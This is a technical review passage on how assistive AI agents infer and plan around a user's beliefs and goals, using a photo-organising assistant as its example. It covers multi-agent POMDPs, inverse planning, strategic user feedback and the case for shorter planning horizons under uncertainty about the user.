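Keeping the user's state separate helps when the user learns. Suppose she undoes most reorganisations in the first week, then sees a few end well and starts letting them run. A transition function that includes her earlier reactions is then out of date. Planning and learning methods for MDPs typically assume that the transition function is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time. When it does change, they lose their guarantees and may never converge to the best policy.

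Treating the user's beliefs as a hidden state can restore stationarity. Her reaction to empty folders changes from week to week, but the rule connecting what she sees, believes and does may stay the same. The assistant then has to track her beliefs instead of relearning her behaviour.

Gori and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is that the user may be responsible for good results. She may have learned to expect the assistant's mistakes and guard against them, for example by copying her folders before it runs. An assistant that judged its policy only by results would wrongly attribute her success to that policy.

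The full game is NEXP-complete even if the user and the assistant share the same rewards and the number of steps is finite, so exact solutions are out of reach in all but small cases. The number of possible policies grows double-exponentially with the horizon, because a policy has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. A single decision-maker with two actions and two possible observations at each step has 2 possible policies for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. A shorter planning horizon therefore saves a great deal of computation, even if the model of the user has no errors.

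Simplifying assumptions can make the game solvable:

- If the designer knows or assumes how the user behaves, only the assistant's policy remains to be found, and the game becomes an ordinary MDP or POMDP.
- If the user's goal is the only thing hidden from the assistant, the game also reduces to a POMDP. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns a person's goal while helping her, works this way.
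- If people adapt to the agent using only a limited memory of what has happened, the game reduces to a POMDP in which the agent can see part of the state directly.
- If each party can see the other's actions, or if one party sees everything, there is less for the other to infer and the computation is lighter.

Gori and colleagues conclude that a designer should think in terms of two agents, although the assistant will most likely run on a single-agent model derived from that analysis. This model still differs from one that ignored the user from the start, because it explains her behaviour by her hidden beliefs and goals instead of treating it as noise. They also note that their framework suits well-defined tasks better than open-ended ones, since it fixes in advance every action each party can take.

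### Where the regress stops

The first of these simplifications is to assume that the designer knows how the user behaves. But her behaviour depends on what she expects the assistant to do, which depends on the policy the designer is still trying to find. Her expectations may also depend on what she thinks the assistant expects of her, and so on without end.

One solution is to limit the nesting to a fixed depth. Zahedi and colleagues defend this by arguing that people rarely reason through many layers of belief, and they report that most existing work also avoids deep nesting. If a user never wonders what the assistant thinks she believes, a layer for those thoughts adds computation without improving predictions. The guessing program uses a shallow limit: its imagined player has a model of a bandit algorithm, with no further layers.

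Even with a fixed depth, the designer must decide what the user expects of the agent. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas et al., 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and shows that the usual methods do not avoid it. To model the human's behaviour by hand, a designer first has to imagine the robot's behaviour. A program can learn the human's behaviour instead, but it needs recordings of people working with a robot that already cooperates.

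Their solution begins with a question: "What if the human could also control the robot?" With one person choosing both sets of actions and seeing everything that either party sees, there is only one decision-maker, and a standard POMDP solver can calculate a value Q for each pair of actions. The method then turns these values into probabilities:

P(a_H, a_R) ∝ exp(Q(a_H, a_R) / T)

Here a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and T is a "temperature". When T is close to 0, the human almost always chooses one of the best pairs. A higher T makes poorer choices more common. The probability that the human takes a particular action is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. At this point the human loses control of the robot and has to act on her own observations, while still assuming that the robot chooses sensibly from the same pairs.

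The method stores the resulting behaviour as a finite-state controller, which is a network of nodes. Each node gives the probabilities of the human's next action, and what she does and sees determines the next node. The method builds one controller for each goal she might have. The robot then takes all of them into account when it plans, without knowing which one describes her, so each controller represents a type of user.

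### Testing the robot with simulated and real partners

You et al. tried this on a four-by-three grid with two broken devices. To repair one, the human had to fetch a component from a toolbox, and then both partners had to perform the repair at the device at the same time. The robot also had a third device to maintain alone. It did not know whether its partner preferred to start with the left device or the right one, and gave each a probability of 0.5.

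The researchers first tested the robot with 150 simulated humans who behaved rather erratically. They then invited 10 people to play the task as a computer game, with eight rounds for each of three robot policies and at most 30 steps per round.

| Temperature the robot assumed | Success with simulated humans | Success with real people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% | 2 minutes |
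| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 38 minutes |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The robot that assumed people would make near-perfect choices failed when they made ordinary mistakes. People often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back to the toolbox. This robot had not predicted that someone would walk away from a broken device, so it got stuck. The other two robots usually recovered because they had allowed for many more possible actions.

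You et al. also tested robots that had each planned for one exact pattern of human behaviour per preference. These robots succeeded in only 3 per cent of runs with the simulated humans, because the humans behaved differently from the patterns the robots had planned for.

The results do not show which temperature is best. The simulated humans came from the same method with T set to 0.5, which favoured the robot that assumed 0.5. With real people, the robot that assumed 0.3 did better, but by only about five rounds out of 80. The real players could also see the whole grid, unlike the humans in the robot's model.

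The size of the human model also limited how far ahead it could predict. At a temperature of 0.3, a controller of 50 nodes covered only 13 of the 15 steps the task needed when the partner preferred the left device. A controller of 100 nodes was enough for either preference. Raising the temperature added branches at every step, so a controller of the same size covered fewer steps. An agent with limited memory may therefore have to choose between representing many possible reactions to its next few actions and fewer reactions over a longer plan.

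You et al. describe their robot as having a second-order mental model because it assumes that the human takes the robot into account. But it does not estimate what a particular person believes about it. Every human in its model expects a competent and cooperative robot. Someone who thought the robot was useless and tried to work around it would fit the model badly, as would the photo assistant's user, who fears deletion.

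### What the user thinks happened while she was away

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner that represents a person's beliefs in more detail. The planner has models of the robot, the human, and the robot as the human sees it. It tracks beliefs up to the second level (beliefs about beliefs), so it can represent that the human doesn't know where a cube is but knows that the robot does.

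The planner stores the human's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. In the main example, a person and a robot have to put coloured cubes into two boxes, and cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. While the person is away fetching a white cube from another table, the robot puts the red cube into the first box. As far as the person knows, the red cube could now be in either box, in the robot's hand or still on the table, so the planner stores four worlds.

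When she returns, she can see that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so the planner removes those two worlds. If the boxes are transparent, she can also see which one holds the cube, and the robot doesn't need to tell her anything. If they are opaque, two worlds remain and she doesn't know where to put the white cube. The planner can then have the robot either wait for her to ask or tell her that the second box is empty.

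With three cubes, the robot can also hold on to a yellow cube from the first table until she is back, then put it into the first box while she watches. Cubes from the same table belong together, so she can work out where the red one went. The photo assistant could similarly leave one folder unfiled until its user returns from lunch. She would then see the photos move from that folder into an album, and could infer what had happened to the other folders.

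The amount of computation depends mainly on how much the robot does unobserved. K is the run length, the maximum number of actions the robot takes while the person is away and can't respond. If the robot has m choices at each step and the person has b choices when they are together, the computation grows roughly as b × mᴷ. In the three-cube task with transparent boxes, raising K from 2 to 4 doubled the largest number of worlds from 7 to 14 and increased computing time from about 10 minutes to 2 hours 46 minutes. With opaque boxes and K at 4, planning took almost three and a half hours.

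Those times are for planning in advance, on problems with at most three cubes. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face interactions. They had tested an earlier version of their framework with users, but had not yet tested the reasoning about second-level beliefs.

The planner also assumes that the person knows which actions the robot can take and what they do, so she can only be wrong or unsure about the state of the world. The planner could represent a user who doesn't know which album her beach photos are in, but not one who thinks that filing them destroys the originals. An annotated model can store the belief about filing, but it has no rule for how that belief changes as she watches the assistant work.

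## How the agent infers what the user believes

The photo assistant can list several things its user might believe about it, but it still has to work out which of them she does believe, usually from her actions alone. A planner calculates actions from beliefs and goals. The assistant can reverse this calculation and look for the beliefs and goals that would have led someone to act as she did. Researchers call this inverse planning.

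### Inverse planning step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Propose several models that the user might hold, and give each one a probability.
2. For each model, compute what a user who held it would do.
3. Compare these predictions with what she did.
4. Apply Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each model by the probability it gave to her action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

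Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 that its user understands how it reorganises a library. Before it touches any folder, it shows her a preview of the finished albums, in which she can move photos around. A user who understands the plan will use the preview correctly with probability 0.8, for example by moving a misfiled photo to the right album. A user who doesn't will do so with probability 0.3. Otherwise she might try to rescue her photos by dragging them back to the old folders. If she uses the preview correctly, the probability that she understands becomes

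(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If she misuses it, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22

With the payoffs from the earlier example, reorganising the library is better than removing duplicates once this probability exceeds about 0.52, so one preview can determine which plan is better. A second correct use would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88 if it is new evidence, but the assistant should give it less weight if she is only repeating the gesture that worked last time.

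The figures 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere, and in inverse planning they come from the second step. Most of the work described here assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the user)

You et al. used the same kind of rule for their simulated partners. β is the inverse of their temperature T, so a higher β means fewer poor choices. Suppose β is 1 and she is looking at the empty folders, where she can either wait or press undo. If she knows that filing comes next, waiting might be worth 2.2 points more to her than undoing, and she waits with probability 0.9. If she thinks the originals are disappearing, undoing might be worth 1.4 points more, and she waits with probability 0.2. These are the acceptance probabilities from the photo example, now calculated from her beliefs.

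β affects how much a click changes the assistant's estimate of what the user believes. If the probability that she misunderstands starts at 0.5, an undo raises it to 0.89 when β is 1, but only to 0.59 when β is 0.2. If the assistant sets β too high because it wrongly assumes she is careful, it will treat her accidental clicks as strong evidence of what she believes.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a more general version, in which an observer infers an agent's goal and the history of its beliefs together. The observer lists every combination of a goal and a starting situation, and gives each a weight. After every action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination, then simulates what happens next. The paper simplifies the calculation by assuming that the observed agent knows its surroundings perfectly.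 The photo assistant cannot assume this about its user, because it is trying to find her mistaken beliefs about the assistant itself.

### One undo with three explanations

Suppose the user presses undo when her folders become empty. She may want to keep her old folders. She may want the new albums but believe the assistant is deleting her originals. Or she may want the albums, understand the plan, and have pressed the wrong key.

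In the table below, the first two users press undo with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.1. The second user, who is worried about her originals, then looks in the trash folder with probability 0.6, and the others do so with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| | At the start | After one undo | After two undos | After one undo and a look in the trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
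| Prefers her old folders | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Thinks the originals are being deleted | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Pressed the wrong key | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the user keeps doing the same thing, the assistant can soon rule out a slip, but repetition will never show whether she has a different goal or a wrong belief, because both would lead to the same clicks. The assistant needs to observe something that the two explanations predict differently, such as whether she looks in the trash. It could also offer to reorganise a copy of the library. A user who is worried about her originals can accept, but one who likes her old folders has little reason to.

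The same problem arises outside photo libraries. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that an observer cannot always identify both a person's goals and her biases from her behaviour. A user who undoes every new album might hate albums, or she might love them and think that the undo button means "accept". Çelikok and colleagues similarly argue that learning what someone wants from her behaviour is an ill-posed problem unless the observer takes into account how she plans. An agent therefore needs further information or an assumption about the user, in addition to the record of her actions.

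Sometimes an action that looks like an error is an unexpected way to reach the same goal. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky discuss this in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers on theory of mind in AI. For example, someone making pancakes can add the eggs, flour and sugar in any order, but an agent that expects one fixed sequence may mistake a harmless change of order for confusion. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky propose storing plans in a form that records only which steps must come before which others.

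### Learning mistaken beliefs from known goals

If an agent already knows what the user wants, it can attribute her odd actions to her beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used this idea to infer users' mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to its controls.

Their method distinguishes the real transition function from the one in the user's head. The agent never observes the second one, because it sees which button she pressed but not what she expected the button to do. It therefore looks for a transition function under which her actions would have been nearly the best available. The value she attaches to action a in state s is

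Q(s, a) = the average, under her transition function, of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

R is the known reward for the task, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the state she expects to reach. She chooses actions by the exponential rule above. The algorithm adjusts its estimate of the transition function she believes in to make her recorded actions as probable as possible, while keeping the values consistent with this equation.

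The algorithm cannot infer a user's beliefs from a single task. If she is trying to reach one target, anything she does is consistent with a belief that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore observed users on several tasks with different targets and required one set of beliefs to explain their actions across all the tasks. They also tried assuming that some real action could produce each effect the user expects, even if she picks the wrong action for it.

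The first experiment simulated a user on a grid of 49 squares who had mixed up the buttons. The one she thought moved her left, for example, might move her down. The algorithm recovered her beliefs more accurately when it had seen her aim for more targets, and when her mix-up was the same everywhere rather than varying from place to place. By analogy, it should be easier to detect a user's belief that the photo assistant deletes everything it moves than a belief that it does so only in certain folders.

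Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Without help they crashed often, and their play best fit a belief that the game ran slower than it did. In the assisted rounds, the program calculated what each key press would have done in the slower game and carried out the action that came closest to that effect in the real one. With this help, participants landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

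The inferred beliefs were useful, but it is less certain that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system works and still plan with a simpler model of it, because the accurate one takes too much thought. Slow reactions might also make someone play as if the game were slower. The distinction hardly matters for a program that corrects key presses, but it does for an agent deciding whether to explain itself, because an explanation will not help a user who already knows the facts and just reacts slowly.

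The beliefs about the game were also simple. The program described each possible version of the game with seven numbers, such as engine power and game speed. The game had no aims for players to misjudge, whereas a user of the photo assistant can be wrong about both its aims and the effects of its actions.

### Inferring goals and biases together

An assistant often does not know the goal of a new user with a new problem. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) have the assistant infer the user's goals and biases at the same time, from how she reacts to advice. They use "bias" broadly, to include a wrong understanding of the problem.

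The assistant suggests actions, and the user remains free to ignore them. In the model of her choice, she first picks the best action a that she can think of. She then considers the suggested action a′ and switches to it with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

Both Q values are her own estimates, so they include any mistakes she makes about the problem. If she rejects advice that looks good, either she wants something else or she sees the problem differently. The assistant keeps a probability for each combination of goal and bias, and updates all the probabilities after each reaction.

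In one experiment, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 places to visit. The assistant did not know which of 20 topics a user liked or how much she minded paying for admission. About half of the users also had a bias that stopped them from considering any place more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a user turns down an art museum, she may dislike art or find the museum too far away. If she then accepts another art museum close to her route, distance is the better explanation.

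The comparison programs learned the user's goal and made decisions for her. From the 18th interaction on, users with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than users with any of those programs. De Peuter and Kaski also tested one assistant that assumed everyone had the distance bias and another that assumed nobody did. The version that inferred the bias significantly outperformed both after 11 interactions.

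A second experiment simulated shop managers who overestimated or underestimated demand for their products. They scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with the advising assistant. A program that knew their true goals and made all the decisions itself scored 187.6.

These results are strong, but the test was easy in one important respect because De Peuter and Kaski generated the simulated users from the same model of choice that the assistant used to interpret them. The assistant therefore always had the right kind of explanation to consider. They did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a human is unlikely. They cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a wrong model of someone's biases can lead to poor conclusions about her goals.

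The biases in both experiments concerned the task. To estimate the user's model of the assistant in the same way, a designer would have to add beliefs about the assistant to the list of candidates. For a trip planner, one candidate might be the belief that a restaurant paid to be recommended, which could explain why a user rejects a good restaurant.

### Users who answer for effect

A user may also act to influence what the assistant learns, like the level 4 user who rejects albums she likes so that it will stop making more. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) worked out how a program can learn from a user who steers it like this. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019 and gives the mathematics behind the word-guessing game, which Çelikok and colleagues compare to Twenty Questions.

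Instead of taking an answer literally, as a report of whether a word is relevant, Peltola and colleagues treat it as a move by someone who is planning:

P(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(h, y; θ))

Here y is her answer, h is the history of questions and answers before it, and θ is what she is looking for. Q is the value to her of giving that answer, which depends on the questions the program will ask next. The program considers different values of θ and gives more weight to those that would make her answers sensible choices.

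A planned answer can be the opposite of a literal one. In one example, a program chooses among ten options in a row, with a good region near each end. It tries the sixth option first, which has a 6 per cent chance of a reward, so a literal answer would almost certainly be "no". The best planned answer is "yes", because it makes the program more likely to try the better region next.

Planned answers can also carry more information than literal ones. Suppose a program has to find the better of two unrelated options. A program that takes answers literally has to ask about both several times. If it correctly models the user as always steering perfectly, one answer is enough, because she says "yes" only when it is already asking about the better option.

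Peltola and colleagues ran 100 simulated games for each combination of user and program. Users who steered the program with their answers got better results even when it was designed to take answers literally, and better still when it was designed for steering. But a program designed for steering did much worse with a user who answered literally. The researchers therefore built a version that combined both assumptions and estimated during the game how much the answers reflected steering (α). It did about as well as a program given the right assumption from the start.

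The ten people who tested the word-guessing game played against both this mixture version and the literal version. Their scores were significantly higher with the mixture version only after 12 of the 15 questions in each round. The participants did not know which version they were playing against, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the researchers had introduced the task as helping a system to find the word quickly, which encourages people to steer the system. People sorting their photos may think much less about what the program will learn.

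The program in this study assumes what the user believes about it instead of inferring it. It assumes that she expects it to take her answers literally and that she plans one question ahead. Her assumed expectation is correct for the literal version of the program but wrong for the mixture version, which allows for her strategy. A user who found this out might change her answers, and the program would then misread them. Peltola and colleagues defend a short planning horizon for the user by arguing that people probably cannot predict an interactive system many steps ahead.

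Katt and Kaski address the same problem in the *ToM4AI 2026* volume. They describe a user by her preferences, the goal of her feedback, and what she thinks the AI currently believes. In one simulation, an AI tried to find a user's favourite option by asking her to score options. When she was right about the AI's initial beliefs, she steered it to much better results than truthful scores would have produced, but when she was wrong about them, her attempts to help could lead to poor results.

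In another simulation, users chose which items to label for a recommendation system. Some labelled their favourites and the items that narrowly missed being acceptable. Katt and Kaski consider this strategy quite reasonable, but the system learned significantly less from it than from labels on random items.

Their AI also receives the user's model of it in advance. To infer that model, the AI would have to consider several versions of what the user thinks it believes and work out her best feedback under each, which would add a large calculation to every update. Kaski also co-wrote the guessing-game and zero-shot assistance papers. Of the three papers, only the guessing-game paper reports a test with people.

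### Asking about what the user left unsaid

By asking a well-chosen question, an agent can distinguish between explanations that it could not tell apart by watching the user. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) studied wishes that people do not mention because they expect them to come true anyway, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She would like to see the river and the city centre on the way, but she does not say so because she thinks every route crosses them. The agent knows about the metro and sends her underground, so she sees neither.

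The agent does not know what map the tourist has in mind, but it has a set of possible maps. For each one, it finds the places that every route to the museum would pass through. The tourist may want to visit these places without having said so. If the agent can visit all of them on the way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it first asks about the places it cannot reach at all, because it will need those answers whatever else she says. In most of the simulated environments with 64 squares, this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every candidate place. Preparing the questions took about five minutes of computing.

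Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single question chosen in this way and one that asked about everything. The second robot asked 22 questions in a scenario about a tour and five in one about fetching coffee. About 69 per cent of participants said they would buy the robot that asked one question. People would understandably prefer one question to 22, and their preference does not show that the robot asked the right one.

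The study gives reason to doubt the method's assumption that users always answer correctly. Participants chose the response that matched the best way of carrying out the task only 68 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them got a question about loading coffee beans wrong. An agent should therefore treat an answer, like a click, as evidence that may be mistaken. A yes-or-no answer that is right 68 per cent of the time raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.68, while one correct use of the preview in the photo example raises it to 0.73.

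### When the user's beliefs change

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay the same while the agent learns them. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it hard to control. De Peuter and Kaski likewise model a user whose way of responding to advice is fixed. A new user of the photo assistant fits neither description, because each preview can teach her something about how the assistant works.

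An assistant that ignores such learning becomes too sure of old conclusions. If its user misuses the preview five times in a row, its estimate of the probability that she understands the preview falls from 0.5 to about 0.002. If she then works out what the preview is for, she has to use it correctly seven times before the assistant considers it more likely than not that she understands. Until then, the assistant plans as if she were still confused.

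The assistant can avoid this by allowing for the user's understanding to change between observations. For example, it might assume that each preview gives a user who does not understand a 0.1 chance of coming to understand. After five misuses, the probability that she understood during the last one is about 0.05, and two correct uses then raise it to 0.62. But the assistant can never become as sure that she is confused as it could without this assumption, even if she stays confused for months.

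The general formula in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* can represent changing beliefs, because it infers a history of beliefs rather than one fixed belief. But someone still has to specify how the beliefs change. A constant chance of 0.1 is crude, since a user learns more from watching a reorganisation succeed than from closing the preview unread. Çelikok and colleagues describe an earlier system by Daee and colleagues (2018) that models this kind of learning. It asks experts for their knowledge and assumes that they update what they know as they use the system. By working backwards through that update, it can separate what an expert already knew from what the system has just told her.

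The photo assistant could do something similar. If the user stops pressing undo after the assistant shows a message saying that the originals are safe, she probably pressed it earlier because she feared her photos would be deleted. If she keeps pressing it, she may never have liked the albums, or she may not have read or believed the message.

### Evidence from conversation

The methods so far choose among beliefs that a designer has listed or described in advance. In conversation, a user may reveal a belief the designer didn't think to include, for example by asking the assistant not to post her holiday photos online when it cannot post anything. A language model could recognise the misunderstanding from her request.

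It is less clear how reliably language models can infer what the user believes. According to a review by Bauer and colleagues in the *ToM4AI 2026* volume, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) found that language models can be useful tools in human-robot interaction but are not reliable at theory of mind. That study is about two years old, and newer models may do better.

Kim, Islam and Goel, in the same volume, describe how a program can use a correction from its user. The program, SAMI, introduces students on an online course to others with similar interests, and has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It uses a language model to extract facts from the students' posts, and sometimes misreads them. In the paper's example, a student writes that she works in Atlanta and was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as her location. When she objects, the proposed design traces the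 error to the step that extracted the location, corrects the record and explains the mistake to her.

The student's objection shows she has noticed what SAMI believes about her. But SAMI corrects only its record of where she lives. A second-order model would also record that she now knows SAMI can misread a post, since this may affect whether she trusts its next suggestion.

Tulli and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for models of the user. A language model might work best as one part of a larger system. It could propose beliefs that would explain what a user has said, and a separate program could then calculate how well each belief predicts her actions. The system would not need a complete list of possible beliefs in advance, but the result would still depend on whether the language model had proposed the right one.

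To test the estimates, researchers could give a language model the transcript of a conversation between a user and an agent, and have it state the probability that the user can predict the agent's next action. They would then ask the user to predict it. If about 70 per cent of the users rated at 0.7 were right, a planner could use that probability without adjusting it.

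## Why errors about the user favour shorter plans

Suppose the photo assistant predicts each of its user's responses correctly with probability 0.9. If its errors are independent, it will be right about five responses in a row 59 per cent of the time, and about ten in a row only 35 per cent of the time. This is the simplest argument for planning less far ahead when the user is hard to predict. But it assumes the errors are independent, and it ignores how serious a wrong prediction would be and whether the planner allows for its own unreliability.

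### How her responses enter the plan

An assistant that only makes suggestions needs the user to reach the next state. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which models an assistant for design work, the next version of a design depends on the current version, the assistant's proposal and the user's decision to accept or reject it. That decision depends on how good the proposal is and on whether the user is able and willing to evaluate it. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI's transition dynamics likewise include a model of how a person reacts to assistance.

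The simplest version needs only an acceptance probability, α, and a description of what the user does when she ignores advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, and Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, both combine these into a new transition function:

T_α(s′ | a, s) = α T(s′ | a, s) + (1 − α) Σ_b π_u(b | s) T(s′ | b, s)

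Here a is the suggested action, and π_u(b | s) is the probability that the user would choose action b in state s if left to herself. The suggestion takes effect with probability α, and otherwise she follows her own habits.

A small error in α can become a large one over several steps. Suppose the assistant estimates that its user accepts each suggestion with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.8. The error is 10 percentage points for a single suggestion, but for a plan that needs ten acceptances, the assistant puts the chance of success at 35 per cent when it is really 11 per cent.

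The errors often won't be independent, though. Suppose all ten responses depend on whether the user thinks the assistant deletes originals, and the assistant is right about what the user thinks with probability 0.9. It will predict all ten responses correctly 90 per cent of the time and may get all ten wrong otherwise. Halving the plan would not make its predictions more likely to be right, although it might limit the damage.

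### Why a longer horizon leaves more room for error

The more elaborate argument for short plans concerns certainty-equivalent planners, which treat their best estimate of the world as true. Such a planner chooses the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because the planner has overestimated its value.

For example, suppose removing duplicates is worth 3 points and the assistant knows this. It is also considering ways to reorganise the library, each worth 2 points. Its estimate for each one is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. With one reorganisation to consider, it wrongly prefers reorganising half the time. With ten, and independent errors, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one looks worth 4 points and the assistant chooses wrongly. Its estimates are no worse than before, but it has more chances to be misled. In machine learning this is called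 overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, for fixed rewards, a longer planning horizon increases the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition function. With a planning discount factor of 0, the only such policy is to take the largest immediate reward in every state, assuming no ties. Raising the discount factor adds policies to the set and never removes any. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when the discount factor is large enough.

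The proof that no policy leaves the set starts with a world in which some policy is best for a short-sighted agent. It then slows that world down by adding a chance at every step that nothing changes. A more far-sighted agent in the slower world ranks the policies in the same order, so the same policy is best for it too.

Jiang and colleagues then derived a limit on the planning loss. This is the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one when both are judged in the real world over the full evaluation horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ,

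loss ≤ (γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

In this formula, γ is the planning discount factor, γₑ is the evaluation discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state.

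The first term bounds the loss from planning too short-sightedly. It falls as γ rises and reaches zero when the planning and evaluation horizons are equal. The second term bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate estimate. It rises with γ, because |Π| grows and errors about later steps accumulate, and it shrinks as the agent gets more data. With enough data, the sum is smallest at some intermediate γ, which moves closer to γₑ as the data increase.

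The formula is much less useful for estimating the size of the loss. The problems in Jiang and colleagues' experiments had 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. No policy could earn more than 100 points, so none could lose more than 100. The agents had between 2.5 and 25 observations of each action in each state, on average. With δ = 0.05, the formula's upper limit on the loss is between 99.7 and 101.3 at γ = 0, and more than 7,000 at γ = 0.99. For the formula to guarantee a loss of less than 50 at even one planning horizon, the agent would need over 500,000 observations of each action in each state.

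The formula also gives its lowest value at γ = 0 for all four dataset sizes in the experiments, so a designer who followed it would build an assistant that never looks ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) plotted the limit for randomly generated problems and found it lowest at intermediate discount factors when the amount of data was also intermediate. The theorem explains why a shorter horizon might help, but experiments are needed to test this.

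The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly and is wrong only about transitions. The photo assistant doesn't know its immediate reward, which depends on whether the user accepts the suggestion. It could therefore misjudge her and choose badly even with a planning horizon of one step. Jiang and colleagues proved a related limit for agents that also estimate rewards, but for these agents they showed only by simulation that the risk of overfitting rises with the planning horizon.

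### What happened on random problems

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and each pair of state and action had a random average reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned about each MDP from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets of each size for every MDP and computed the agent's policy with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They then measured how well each policy did in the true MDP at the evaluation discount factor of 0.99.

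The best planning discount factor was on average between 0.4 and 0.65. By the usual conversion, this is a planning horizon of about two or three steps in a problem with an evaluation horizon of 100. The best discount factor rose as the agent received more data, both on average and in almost all of the 1,000 individual problems.

Jiang and colleagues found a related effect when the agent had a perfect model but too little computing time to use it fully. Their planner simulated many possible futures in a standard test problem where a robot looks for valuable rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, the planner always did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. So even an assistant with a perfect simulation of its user might do better with a shorter plan if it can run the simulation only a limited number of times.

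These results are convincing for problems of this kind, but an assistant learns about its user under worse conditions. The simulated agents tried actions at random, so they gathered data on all parts of the problem. A photo assistant that mostly removes duplicates would learn a lot about how its user reacts to that and almost nothing about how she reacts to empty folders. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit of a lower discount factor depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data and on how quickly the process moved between states.

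Amit and colleagues also proved that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty that discourages overfitting, so designers can look for other ways to limit overfitting. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares a lower discount factor with a prior, a set of initial assumptions about the transition function that keeps the agent from relying too heavily on a few observations. It also discusses planning as if the agent will sometimes act at random. An assistant that expects its user to ignore some suggestions and do something random instead solves the same equation, so modelling imperfect acceptance may itself reduce overfitting.

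### When looking ahead gains little

Jiang and colleagues' limit takes account of the size of a problem but not its structure. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derived one that does. They separated the loss from planning too short a distance ahead, which they call bias, from the loss due to an inaccurate model, which they call variance. Both depend on two properties of the problem:

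- Value-function variation is the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent acts optimally. If it is small, it matters little where the agent ends up.
- Action variation is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. If it is zero, the agent can't influence what happens next and has no reason to look ahead.

Lefebvre and Durand's limit is often lower than the earlier one, especially when the agent's model is fairly accurate or the discount factor is close to 1. A designer still can't use it to choose the exact horizon, because computing it requires knowing the true problem.

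Their result has a consequence for assistants that they do not discuss. Suppose the user accepts every suggestion with the same probability α. What she does when she ignores a suggestion does not depend on what the assistant suggested, so in the transition function that includes her, changing the suggestion affects the next state only α times as much as it would if she always accepted. At α = 0.2, the action variation is a fifth of its original size. An assistant whose user rarely listens has little control over the future, so it usually loses less by planning only a step or two ahead. This holds even if the assistant knows α exactly.

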